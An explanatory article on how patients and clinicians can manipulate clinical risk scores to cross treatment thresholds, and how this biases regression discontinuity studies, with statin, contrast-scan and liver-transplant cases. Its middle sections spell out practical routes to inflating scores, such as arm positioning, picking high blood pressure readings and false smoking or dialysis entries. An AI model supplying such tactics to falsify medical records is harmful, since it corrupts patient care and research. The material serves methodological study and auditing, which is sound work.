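# Manipulation of risk scores to obtain treatment, and its effect on regression discontinuity estimates

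## Treatment thresholds and how they reveal a treatment's effect

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the probability that the patient will suffer some event within a stated time. Clinicians often use this probability, called the patient's risk score, to decide whom to treat. They offer a treatment to patients who score at or above a fixed value, the threshold, and generally not to those who score below it. This rule also lets researchers measure the treatment's effect. Patients just above the threshold are much like patients just below it, so if only those above get the treatment, a difference in the two groups' later health probably comes from the treatment. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design and the score its running variable.

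The method can fail when people know the rule. A patient who wants the treatment, or a clinician who wants it for the patient, may be able to change the formula's inputs so that the score crosses the threshold. This is manipulation, meaning any act that makes the recorded score differ from what the clinic would have recorded if no treatment had depended on it. The word does not imply wrongdoing. If manipulation is common, the patients on the two sides of the threshold may no longer be alike, and the estimated effect may be wrong.

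### Risk scores and statins

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a convenient example because clinicians prescribe them to healthy people based on their predicted risk. In England, NICE, the national clinical guidance body, tells clinicians to use a model named QRISK3 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and to offer atorvastatin, a statin, to people who score 10% or more. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (Geneletti, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2015) uses an earlier UK threshold of 20%.

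American practice changed in 2026, with a new guideline and a new risk model, PREVENT. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that treatment is now advisable at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and reasonable from 3% to just under 5% after a discussion between clinician and patient. The new guideline made nearly 25 million more US adults eligible for a statin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk. A great many prescriptions therefore depend on the threshold and risk formula a committee chooses.

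Geneletti and colleagues describe the usual formula as a logistic regression. It has the form

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

where the $x$'s are the patient's inputs and the $b$'s are weights that the model's developers estimated from other people's records. Anyone with the calculator can change one input and watch the risk move. The output is also less exact than a percentage suggests. NICE's committee agreed that no tool is very good at telling who will have a cardiovascular event and who will not, and nobody would claim that a person at 10.1% is in a different medical condition from a person at 9.9%.

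### Why treated and untreated patients make a poor comparison

Suppose a clinic offers a statin to every patient with a predicted ten-year risk of 10% or more and to nobody else, and everyone offered it accepts. The risk predictions are accurate, and the statin prevents one event in five. A researcher wants to estimate the statin's effect from the clinic's records.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. The treatment's effect on that patient is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either takes the statin or does not, so researchers estimate average effects over groups.

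The obvious average is a bad one. Say that the clinic's treated patients would have had an average risk of 20% without the drug, and have 16% with it, while its untreated patients have an average risk of 5%. The records then show 11 percentage points more events among people on statins. With $D=1$ for treated patients and $D=0$ for untreated ones, the comparison splits into two parts:

$$E[Y|D=1]-E[Y|D=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)|D=1] + \big(E[Y(0)|D=1]-E[Y(0)|D=0]\big)$$

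The drug's effect on the people who took it is −4 points. This is outweighed by the +15 point gap that would have existed between the treated and untreated groups even without the drug, because the clinic treats the people most likely to fall ill.

Researchers can try to remove the gap by adjusting for age, blood pressure and other recorded variables. Calonico, Jawadekar and colleagues (2024), in *Regression discontinuity design studies*, point out that investigators cannot always measure every relevant difference, or measure it correctly, and that whatever they miss still affects the estimate.

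### The jump at the threshold

The threshold offers a way around this problem. Two psychologists, Thistlethwaite and Campbell, introduced the idea in 1960 to study whether merit awards affected students' later careers. Students received the award if their test score reached a set mark. As Lee and Lemieux (2009) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, there seemed to be no reason other than the award for later achievement to change suddenly at that mark, so a sudden change there could be attributed to the award.

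Let $X$ be the risk score and $c$ the threshold, here 10%. At or above $c$ the researcher sees only outcomes with the treatment, and below $c$ only outcomes without it. At no score do both kinds appear. Some assumption has to carry information across the line, and the one that researchers make is that

$$E[Y(0)|X=x] \ \text{ and } \ E[Y(1)|X=x] \ \text{ are continuous in } x \text{ at } x=c.$$

This is the continuity condition. In words, if nobody took the statin, patients at 9.99% would on average fare almost exactly as patients at 10.01% would, and likewise if everybody took it. Risk may rise with the score, even steeply, so long as it does not leap at 10%. Given this condition, the outcomes of patients just below the threshold stand in for what would have happened, untreated, to patients just above it, and

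$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)|X=c] = \lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y|X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y|X=x].$$

The left-hand side is the effect at the threshold, or the average effect of treatment among patients whose score is 10%. The right-hand side is the jump in mean outcome, which can be estimated from the records. The effect at the threshold is weak evidence about a patient at 30%, for whom the drug might have a much larger effect.

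In a narrow band around its threshold, the invented clinic has 1,000 patients on each side. Events occur in 100 of the untreated patients (10%) and 80 of the treated patients (8%). The jump is −2 percentage points, which is the true effect by construction. With real data, a sample of this size would leave the effect quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.5 to +0.5 points. The clinic's percentages are therefore best read as long-run averages without sampling error.

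The continuity condition can fail without manipulation if something besides the treatment changes at the threshold. This may happen in England. Under NICE's quality standard *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025), adults who score 10% or more should also get tailored advice on diet and lifestyle within three months of their score. Unless patients below 10% get similar advice, a jump in heart attacks at 10% would reflect the combined effect of the advice and the drug.

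### How far from the threshold to look

Few patients score exactly 10%, so a study has to include people within some distance of that score, called the bandwidth. Calonico and colleagues give the example of a blood pressure treatment that starts at 140 mm Hg. Whether a person records 139 or 141 is largely luck, whereas people at 110 and 160 probably differ in many ways. A bandwidth of 15 would include readings from 125 to 155.

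The estimate gets worse as the band widens. Suppose the researcher includes all the clinic's patients with scores from 8% to 12%, spread evenly. Untreated patients in this band have an average risk of 9%. The treated patients would have averaged 11% without the statin, which reduces their risk to 8.8%. The difference in means is now −0.2 points, only a tenth of the effect, because the treated group started out at higher risk.

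Researchers account for this slope by fitting a separate line on each side and comparing the heights of the two lines at $c$. The lines are usually straight and give more weight to patients nearer the threshold. In the clinic, the lines reach the threshold at 10% and 8%, and the difference recovers the effect of −2 percentage points. Real relationships are seldom quite straight, so a wide bandwidth still brings some bias, while a narrow one leaves few patients and a noisy estimate. Researchers usually choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance.

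Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, warn that at this bandwidth an ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 80% of the time, because it does not account for the remaining bias. They recommend intervals that subtract an estimate of the bias and widen to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Whether a published study uses such intervals is one of the easier things for a reader to check.

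### When care departs from the rule

So far everyone at the clinic has followed the rule, which makes the design "sharp". Real statin prescribing doesn't always follow the threshold. NICE tells clinicians not to rule out a statin for a patient below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or the clinician suspects that the score understates the risk, and patients above 10% may decline. Giving or withholding treatment against the rule without changing the score is an override. Overrides make the design "fuzzy", meaning that crossing the threshold changes the probability of treatment by less than 100 percentage points.

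Researchers then measure two jumps, the one in the outcome and the one in treatment, and divide:

$$\text{effect of treatment}=\frac{\text{jump in mean outcome at } c}{\text{jump in proportion treated at } c}.$$

Suppose 20% of the clinic's patients just below the threshold take a statin anyway, and only 70% of those just above it do. If the drug lowers everyone's risk from 10% to 8%, events occur in 9.6% of patients just below the threshold and 8.6% of those just above. The event rate falls by 1 percentage point at the threshold, while the share of patients treated rises by 50 points. Dividing −1 by 0.5 gives −2 points, the drug's effect. When the effect varies between patients, this ratio gives the average effect for "compliers", the patients who would take the drug if they scored above the threshold but not if they scored below it.

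This interpretation needs further assumptions. Crossing the threshold must appreciably change the share of people treated, because dividing by a change near zero makes the estimate unreliable. It must not cause anyone to go without treatment they would otherwise have received. It must also affect the outcome only through the treatment, which researchers cannot confirm from the data.

Cattaneo and colleagues use a South African HIV programme with 11,306 patients as an example. Clinics offered immediate antiretroviral drugs to patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, was below 350. Here low scores bring the treatment, which changes only the signs of the jumps at the threshold. Falling below 350 raised the proportion who started the drugs by 21 percentage points, and the proportion still in care 6 to 18 months later by 14 points. Dividing 0.14 by 0.21 gives 0.67, so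 starting the drugs raised retention among compliers by about 67 points, with an interval from 34 to 100.

That is a huge effect, and the estimate may be too high. A doctor who sees a low count may order more tests or talk to the patient differently, and the patient may come back for those reasons. The division would then overstate the drugs' effect, because some of the 14 points would come from the doctor's reaction.

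The same data show that a narrow band makes the estimate less precise. The main estimate uses counts within about 114 of the threshold. When the researchers kept only patients with counts between 346 and 354, about 120 people remained, the estimated jump in retention shrank to 2 points, and its interval ran from 20 points in one direction to 16 in the other. Widening the band to 330 to 370 gave nearly the same result as the main estimate.

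### Chance near the threshold

Continuity concerns averages that are only partly observed, so it is hard to judge whether it holds at a given clinic. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, replaced it with a condition on how people get their scores. Character and effort may influence a person's score to any degree, provided that some chance remains. Formally, each person's score has a probability density that is continuous at the threshold. When the score is a vote share, for example, experienced and ambitious candidates win more often, but no candidate controls the last few votes.

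The consequence follows from Bayes' rule. Let $w$ stand for everything about a person that was settled before the score, including things no record contains. Among people who score $x$, the proportion of type $w$ is

$$\Pr(w|x)=\frac{f(x|w)\,\Pr(w)}{f(x)},$$

where $f(x|w)$ is the density of scores for that type and $f(x)$ the density for everybody. If $f(x|w)$ has no break at the threshold for any type, neither does the left-hand side. The mix of people just above is then the same as the mix just below, much as if a coin had decided who crossed. Some types may be far likelier than others to score near 10%, and they count for more in the estimated effect, but each is as likely to land just above as just below.

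Lee's result holds only in the limit as scores approach the threshold. Some researchers analyse a small window around the threshold as though it were a randomised trial, comparing plain averages on each side. Cattaneo and colleagues note that this requires more than continuity, because the score must be unrelated to the outcome inside the window. The clinic's narrow band meets this condition, unlike its 8%-to-12% band.

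### Contrast scans and kidney function

Doctors had long believed that the contrast dye injected for some scans harms the kidneys, but patients who get such scans differ from patients who do not. Goulden, Rowe, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intravenous Radiocontrast With Kidney Function*, therefore used a treatment threshold to study the dye's effect. When doctors suspect a blood clot in the lung, they measure D-dimer, a substance in the blood, and typically order a contrast scan if it exceeds 500 ng/mL. The study covered all 156,028 adults who had the test in emergency departments in Alberta, Canada, between 2013 and 2018.

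*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains the study for physicians. Across the whole sample, patients above the threshold were about 60 years old on average and patients below it about 50, a difference that alone would bias a simple comparison of kidney outcomes. Near the threshold, the age gap was much smaller and other measured characteristics were similar.

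Crossing the threshold changed the later filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function, by −0.1 units (95% interval −1.2 to 1.1), against an initial average of 86. For compliers, the patients who were scanned only because they crossed the threshold, the scan changed it by −0.4 (−4.9 to 4.0). The second interval is nearly four times as wide as the first, which implies that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a scan by about 25 percentage points.

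The study found no evidence of harm, though it could not exclude a modest loss. Among patients with diabetes the estimate was −6.4, with an interval from −15.4 to 0.2, and that group deserves a larger study. Incomplete follow-up is another weakness. REBEL EM's *Intravenous Contrast and Long-Term Kidney Impairment*, a review for emergency physicians, notes that only 54% of patients had later kidney measurements. If having a scan affected who came back for a blood test, the two sides of the threshold could differ for that reason alone.

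Cattaneo and Titiunik think manipulation is unlikely here because patients could not control their D-dimer levels. A cardiovascular score is easier to manipulate because it relies on a person measuring blood pressure and on the patient's own answer about smoking, and the clinician can see on the screen how far the total is from the 10% threshold.

People can influence their scores without biasing the estimate, provided they lack precise control, which is the ability to put a score on a chosen side of the threshold. Lee and Lemieux illustrate this with an exam on which a mark of 50% earns a scholarship. If half the questions are trivial and only the abler students know this, those students can check their answers until they are sure of passing. Everyone who narrowly fails then comes from the other group, so the students on the two sides of the threshold are not comparable. If the questions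 are hard, the abler students can still work for a better mark but cannot guarantee one, and luck decides who passes near 50%. The clinic's estimate of −2 points rests on the assumption that neither patients nor staff have precise control.

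## Who could change a patient's score, and how

Whether anyone can precisely control a risk score depends on its inputs and who enters them. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that patients or clinicians may influence the score, its timing, or the way staff measure and record it. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) assume that patients and clinicians cannot systematically alter a model's inputs, and add that estimates could be biased if they can. A researcher can check that assumption against the model's list of inputs before looking at any outcomes.

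Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call the score a person would have had without manipulation the "latent score". Their example is a school exam, where a mark can differ from its latent value because a student cheats or retakes the exam, or because a teacher raises a failing mark. Each of these has an equivalent for patients' risk scores in clinics.

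### Five questions for each input

An analyst can list every input to the model and record who supplies it, who could check it, how far it could move the score, how much effort or risk changing it would involve, and whether the person who supplies it knows the threshold. An input is a concern when one person, or two people who talk to each other, can both change it and find out the threshold. A nurse who takes a blood pressure with the calculator open can do both, whereas a laboratory technician who measures cholesterol can change the result but has no reason to know the threshold.

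How far an input can move the score is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the invented clinic, which treats at 10%, uses the Pooled Cohort Equations, a US model from 2013. NHLBI's *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk* (2013), from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, gives the ten-year risk for White men as

$$\text{risk}=1-0.9144^{\exp(s-61.18)}$$

where $s$ is a weighted sum of the patient's inputs, most of them in logarithms. The weight on the logarithm of systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 1.764 for men who take no blood pressure drugs.

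Take a White man of 60 with a total cholesterol of 210 mg/dL, an HDL cholesterol of 56 and a systolic pressure of 136 mmHg. He doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no blood pressure drugs. His score is 9.2%. If only his recorded pressure changes, the quantity $-\ln(1-\text{risk})$ rises in proportion to the pressure raised to the power 1.764, so the pressure $p$ that takes him to 10% satisfies

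$$\left(\frac{p}{136}\right)^{1.764}=\frac{\ln(1-0.10)}{\ln(1-0.092)}\approx1.092,\qquad p\approx136\times1.092^{1/1.764}\approx143.$$

Seven extra points of blood pressure therefore make him eligible for a statin.

Common ways of holding the arm can account for most of those seven points. In a trial of 133 adults reported by Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024), systolic readings were 3.9 mmHg higher with the hand in the lap than with the arm on a desk, and 6.5 mmHg higher with the arm hanging at the side, according to Epocrates, a clinical reference service. Crossed legs raise the reading too, according to *A Survey on Blood Pressure Measurement Technologies*. For the man at 9.2%, a hand in the lap would give a score of 9.6% and a hanging arm 9.95%, which a calculator that rounds to whole numbers would show as 10%. Scott, Redaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Regression discontinuity analysis for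 pharmacovigilance*, thought that patients would find it difficult to manipulate a QRISK score, but that a general practitioner could in theory do it by rounding for patients very close to the threshold.

The table applies the same equation to the man's other inputs, changing one at a time.

| Input | Who supplies it | Who could check it | Effect on a score of 9.2% | Cost of moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
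| Systolic pressure | Nurse, doctor or home monitor | Anyone who repeats the measurement | 143 instead of 136 mmHg gives 10.0% | A few minutes |
| Smoking | Patient | A laboratory that tests for nicotine by-products | "Yes" gives 14.5% | A lie that stays on the record |
| Blood pressure drugs | Patient or clinician | Anyone who can see the prescriptions | "Yes" gives 10.7% | A wrong tick, easy to spot |
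| Diabetes | Clinician | Anyone who can see the blood sugar results | "Yes" gives 17.0% | A false diagnosis that affects later care |
| Total cholesterol | Laboratory | The laboratory | 231 instead of 210 mg/dL gives 10.0% | Another blood sample, and luck |
| Age | Clinic's records | Anyone | 61 instead of 60 gives 9.99% | A year's wait |

The row for blood pressure drugs would be easy to miss. Recording him as treated is enough to move him past 10% with the same reading, because the equation gives treated pressure a slightly larger weight, 1.797 instead of 1.764.

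US clinicians no longer use this equation to decide on statins, since the 2026 guideline replaced it with PREVENT and its thresholds of 5% and 3%. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), so an old score of 10% corresponds very roughly to a new one of 5% or 6%. The 10% mark still matters because Khan and Eaton list a high-intensity statin for patients at or above it. Someone in an American clinic might therefore want to move a score across 3%, 5% or 10%, and a researcher would have to redo the seven-point calculation with PREVENT's weights for each.

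### The routes

Some people get treatment because a doctor overrides their score. Geneletti and colleagues consider patients who persuade their doctor to prescribe a statin despite a low score, and think this is unlikely to happen systematically. Others change the recorded score, which they can do in several ways.

The simplest way to change a score is to report something false. Clinics usually take the patient's word for smoking and many symptoms, and for weight when the appointment is by telephone. A clinician can also enter a false answer, such as ticking "smoker" for somebody who gave up years ago. These false answers tend to move the recorded score well past the threshold. Few clinics would order a nicotine test to check, and the main deterrent is that the entry might cause problems later, for instance with an insurance application.

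A nurse can raise a patient's recorded blood pressure by choosing among genuine readings, which is less like lying than recording a false one. Suppose the man's readings vary independently around 136 with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg. A single reading then has about a 16% chance of reaching 143. If the nurse takes three readings and records the highest, the chance is about 40%. If the clinic's policy is to record the average, choosing the highest is manipulation even though every reading is real.

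Staff can also repeat the measurement until the score crosses the threshold. With up to five attempts, the man at 9.2% crosses about 58% of the time. The probability is the same as for picking the highest of five readings, but here staff decide whether to continue based on the results so far. Nobody remeasures a patient who is already at 10.1%, so patients only cross upwards. This can bias the estimate even though nobody controls the next reading (see the section on bias).

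Clinics routinely repeat some measurements and not others, often for good reason. HealthDay's *Repeated BP Measures Linked to Drop in Initially Elevated BP* (2018) describes a study of an electronic alert that reminded staff to measure again when a first reading was high. The repeat was linked to a systolic pressure 8 mmHg lower. Part of that drop is probably chance, because unusually high readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The alert appeared only at 140/90 or above, according to Medical Xpress (2018), so a patient at 138 kept the first reading. If a clinic follows such a rule regardless of how it affects statin treatment, the repeat is part of the latent score. An alert that appeared when the risk score was just under 10% would lead staff to manipulate scores systematically.

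A clinician can instead choose when to calculate the score. The man at 9.2% reaches 9.99% on his next birthday with no other change, so a doctor who wants him treated may book the review for the week after it. Scott and colleagues studied records from when the English threshold was 20%, in which 23,015 patients had a first score from 10% to just under 20%. Doctors scored 3,496 of them again within 15 months. Of these, 484 now had a score of 20% or more, and 139 of the 484 went on to receive a statin. Most of the repeats may have been routine. The study used only each patient's first score, which excludes repeats, but a clinician can also choose when to calculate a first score.

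Clinicians also control which diagnoses are recorded, and here the incentive can come from an organisation. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) discusses Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for patients with higher risk scores. Insurers pay contractors to search patients' charts for further diagnoses because the extra codes bring in more than the search costs. The same method would work for moving a patient across a treatment threshold. Even if a code found this way is correct, it would move the score away from its latent value if nobody would have looked for it otherwise.

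Some items have no right answer to check against. The Wells score, which doctors use to judge the chance of a blood clot in the lung, adds 3 points if the doctor considers a clot at least as likely as any other diagnosis. In a common version of the rule, patients who total more than 4 go straight to a scan. A doctor who wants the scan can sincerely convince herself that a clot is the most likely explanation, and an auditor would struggle to show that she was wrong.

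Finally, a patient can temporarily change the input itself. Strong coffee, a hurried walk to the clinic or a few days without their tablets can raise a patient's blood pressure reading, and drinking a lot of water can raise their weight. The measurement is accurate, but the patient's ten-year risk has not changed.

### Real improvement, and patients who want to stay below

A patient who learns that his score is 10.2% and dislikes the idea of a daily pill may lose weight and walk more until it falls to 9.7%. This lasting change, prompted by the threshold, lowers his risk of a heart attack as well as his score. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) expresses this by writing the score as $X(c)$, which can vary with the threshold $c$. Its example is a student who studies harder because of the pass mark, which may raise both the test score and later results. Bong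 (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, instead assumes that people change only the information that decides eligibility, not their potential outcomes. Drinking coffee before a blood pressure reading fits this assumption, but losing weight does not. When going through the inputs, a researcher should note which kind of change each one allows.

Some people, like the patient with the diet, may want to stay below a threshold because they fear side effects or worry about what a "high risk" label will mean for insurance or a job. A clinic may also want to keep scores low, either to meet a target for the share of patients with controlled blood pressure or because it has too few appointments for everyone who qualifies. Each way of raising a score has a counterpart that lowers it. For example, smokers can deny smoking, and nurses can record the lowest of three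 readings. If some patients move up across the threshold while others move down, the changes may partly cancel in a count of patients on each side, even though the two groups are quite different.

### When moving the score is worth the trouble

Ishihara and Sawada set out a small model of a teacher who can raise a student's mark, and it serves equally well for a clinician. Let $R^*$ be the patient's latent score, $R$ the recorded one and $c$ the threshold. The clinician places a value $\beta$ on getting this patient treated, and each percentage point of movement costs $\kappa$ in effort, risk or conscience. The clinician chooses $R$ to make

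$$\beta\cdot\mathbf 1\{R\ge c\}-\kappa\,|R-R^*|$$

as large as possible, where the first term is $\beta$ if the patient qualifies and zero otherwise. A patient already at or above $c$ needs no help. For a patient below, the cheapest way to gain $\beta$ is to move the score exactly to $c$, at a cost of $\kappa(c-R^*)$. This is worth doing if

$$c-\frac{\beta}{\kappa}\le R^*<c.$$

Clinicians therefore move patients up to the threshold from a band of scores just below it, which Bong calls the manipulation band. If the clinic's staff think treatment justifies raising a score by up to 0.8 percentage points, the band runs from 9.2% to 10%. For the man of 60, that means up to seven points of blood pressure. Few recorded scores will then fall inside the band, and many will be at 10%.

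Real clinicians differ in $\beta$ and $\kappa$, so the band has no sharp lower edge. Suppose one patient in five has a clinician willing to raise a score, and the most these clinicians would add is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 points. At 9.9%, seven-eighths of the willing clinicians would move the patient across the 10% threshold, so 17.5% of patients move. At 9.4%, only a quarter would, so 5% of patients move. The largest share of patients is therefore missing just below the threshold, where the regression discontinuity design gets most of its information.

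The assumption that the difficulty of changing a score grows steadily with distance from the threshold suits blood pressure better than it suits a tick box. Another blood pressure reading takes the same few minutes for everybody, but it is more likely to succeed for patients close to the threshold. With the scatter assumed earlier and the same starting pressure of 136, a single repeat would carry a patient over 10% about 45% of the time from 9.9%, against 16% from 9.2%. Falsely recording a patient as a smoker is equally difficult at any distance, and for a White man of 60 it is enough to reach 10% from any score above about 6.3%. If lying about smoking were common, the band would be several points wide and the people who moved would land well above the threshold, so a check that looked only at scores just over 10% would miss them. This is a reason to ask the five questions before choosing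 a check.

Bong works out the width of the band of scores from which people move to the threshold, assuming a cost that grows with the square of the distance. In the simplest case, where treatment is worth 1 and moving a distance $d$ costs $\lambda d^2/2$, people move if $d\le\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. Quadrupling $\lambda$ halves the band. Groups with different costs have different bands under the same announced threshold. At a clinic, the band is probably wider for patients who own a home monitor, know the rule or have a sympathetic doctor, and these patients may also be healthier or more careful in other ways. People in Bong's model act on a private incentive, so someone whom the treatment would harm may still try to qualify.

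### Strategic classification and hidden rules

Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by being accepted and will change features only if the cheapest way to be accepted costs less than 2. The rejected people who would do so form the same kind of band as before, but with many inputs instead of one score. Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features, knowing that they will respond.

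Hardt and colleagues show how Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost function is "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point, or zero if that difference is negative. Their example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, where the cost of going from 50 to 100 is the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

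The assumption of separable costs fits clinics badly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction, and describes this as unrealistic. A nurse has to measure again whether the aim is a lower reading or a higher one. The paper also lets people prefer different results, whereas Hardt and colleagues assume everyone seeks acceptance. That extension is needed for patients who would rather stay below 10%.

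Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret can prevent manipulation for long, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A doctor with access to the software could do so in an afternoon by entering imaginary patients. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies what happens when people know only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Hiding the current rule can then increase the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes in the worst case. One reason is that people with a wrong idea of the rule may change their features even when no available change would get them accepted, which makes it harder to learn their original features. The increase in mistakes can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people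 remember old rules.

This result counts wrong decisions, but a researcher estimating a treatment's effect cares whether people can aim at the threshold. Suppose staff believe that the clinic treats at about 10% when the real value is 10.6%. Patients whose scores they raise to 10% remain untreated and create no break at 10.6%. Keeping the threshold secret could therefore protect the estimate without improving treatment decisions. This is hardly possible for statins, because the thresholds in national guidelines are public.

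### Calculators, points scores and models that use the health record

The kind of model determines how much of it people can see and how finely they can adjust the score. Merck Manuals' *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment (10-year, Revised Pooled Cohort Equations 2018)* is a typical published calculator, a web page with a box for each input, a setting for the number of decimal places, and the full equation underneath. Anyone can work backwards from 10% to the blood pressure required, as above. Because several inputs are continuous, a person can place the score just over the threshold without leaving anything odd in the record.

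A points score is even more transparent but much coarser. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues mention CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat and to decide on blood thinners. It gives one or two points for each item on a short list, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure, and a doctor can add it up without a computer. Because the score changes only in whole points, all patients who are one point short are equally far from treatment. Whether a doctor could move one of them over the threshold depends on whether a doubtful item, such as a mild and poorly documented case of heart failure, could count. Auditing is easier because the researcher has only a few yes-or-no entries to compare with the rest of the record.

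Scores are hardest to manipulate when the model draws its inputs automatically from the health record. The US Veterans Health Administration uses such a model to identify patients at high risk of suicide, who then receive safety planning. If the model has many inputs, a clinician typically sees a flag but has little idea which entry would trigger it. The threshold may also change. In a simulation by Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues, a programme that could accept only 30% of patients reset its threshold every 100 patients, and the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. The person taking a measurement might therefore not know the current threshold. An organisation with enough data could still learn which codes matter, and Medicare Advantage insurers have a strong incentive to do so.

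A model with several hundred inputs is also the hardest to audit, because it isn't practical to ask the five questions about each one. A workable shortcut is to take patients slightly below the threshold, change one input at a time by an amount someone could plausibly arrange, and rank the inputs by how many patients cross. The questions can then start with the highest-ranked inputs, since one billing code or one nurse's free-text entry may account for most of the crossings.

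## Where scores are known to have been manipulated

The clearest evidence that clinicians change patients' scores comes from organ transplantation. Donor organs are scarce, so an allocation office ranks the patients on a waiting list by urgency and offers each organ to the highest-ranked patient it suits. To get the organ, a patient must outrank everyone else who could use it, rather than reach a published threshold. The doctors who report the patient's condition usually want that patient to get the organ.

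Economists have looked for sudden changes in medical practice when the ranking rules changed, and German inspectors have compared reported data with hospital records. The hospital records are better evidence, because medical practice can change for reasons other than manipulation.

### Intensive care and livers in the United States

Until March 2002, a US liver patient in an intensive care unit ranked ahead of every local patient outside one. Doctors decide who needs intensive care, so a transplant centre could move patients up the list by admitting them to intensive care. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, recounts press reports that some intensive care patients in a University of Illinois programme in Chicago spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. Medicare, the federal health insurer, fined the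 university $2 million.

On 1 March 2002, the ranking of patients waiting for a liver transplant stopped counting intensive care and began to use the MELD score. The score predicts a patient's risk of death from three blood tests: bilirubin, creatinine and INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although the average MELD score at transplant rose from 18.3 to 20.0. Sicker patients should need intensive care more often, so many of the earlier admissions were probably meant to gain priority.

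Competition between centres supports this reading. The country had 50 organ allocation areas, 23 of them with a single transplant centre, and about three-quarters of livers stayed in the area where they were donated. A centre with no local rival had little to gain from putting patients in intensive care to raise their priority, since its patients mostly competed with each other. Where several centres shared a list, a centre that didn't do this could expect to lose livers to the others.

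| Area | Recipients from intensive care, before | After | Their average MELD score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive care use fell by 12.7 percentage points in areas with several centres and by 3.4 points in areas with one. If it would have fallen by 3.4 points everywhere without competition, competition accounted for about 9 of the original 26.8 points in areas with several centres, or a third of the intensive care recipients there.

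The table also gives a rough idea of how ill the extra patients were. Suppose that the 14.1% who still came from intensive care after the reform were the ones who needed it, and that the same kind of patients, with an average score of 31.3, were there before. The other 12.7% must then have had an average score of about

$$\frac{26.8\times26.0-14.1\times31.3}{12.7}\approx20.$$

Recipients from outside intensive care had an average score of about 16 before the reform. The extra patients were therefore sicker than the typical recipient, but much less sick than the usual intensive care patient.

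This fits Snyder's most surprising result. If centres had been pushing healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, recipients in areas with several centres should have become sicker after the reform, relative to recipients elsewhere, but Snyder found no evidence that they did. If two rival centres each put their five sickest patients into intensive care, all ten would move to the top of the waiting list, where most of them would have been anyway. The livers would go to roughly the right people, but a researcher who used intensive care as a measure of illness would be badly misled.

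Snyder did not check individual patients' notes, so the evidence of manipulation is indirect. The link between competition and intensive care use is solid. Each additional centre in an area went with an extra fall in intensive care use of 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, whichever other differences between areas Snyder adjusted for. The estimates for how ill the intensive care patients were are noisier, and are no longer significant at the 5% level with the fullest adjustments.

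### False dialysis reports in Germany

Snyder describes the blood tests behind the MELD score as markedly harder to manipulate than intensive care status. Germany also ranked liver patients by MELD, and doctors at several German centres manipulated it anyway, usually without touching a blood sample. The standard formula is

$$\text{MELD}=3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin})+11.2\ln(\text{INR})+9.57\ln(\text{creatinine})+6.43,$$

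with bilirubin and creatinine in mg/dl. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes it, so a patient on dialysis can have a misleadingly good reading. The rules allowed for this. As Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained in its judgment on the best-known case, BGH (2017), anyone who had dialysis twice in the week before the test received a creatinine value of 4.0, the maximum, whatever the laboratory had measured.

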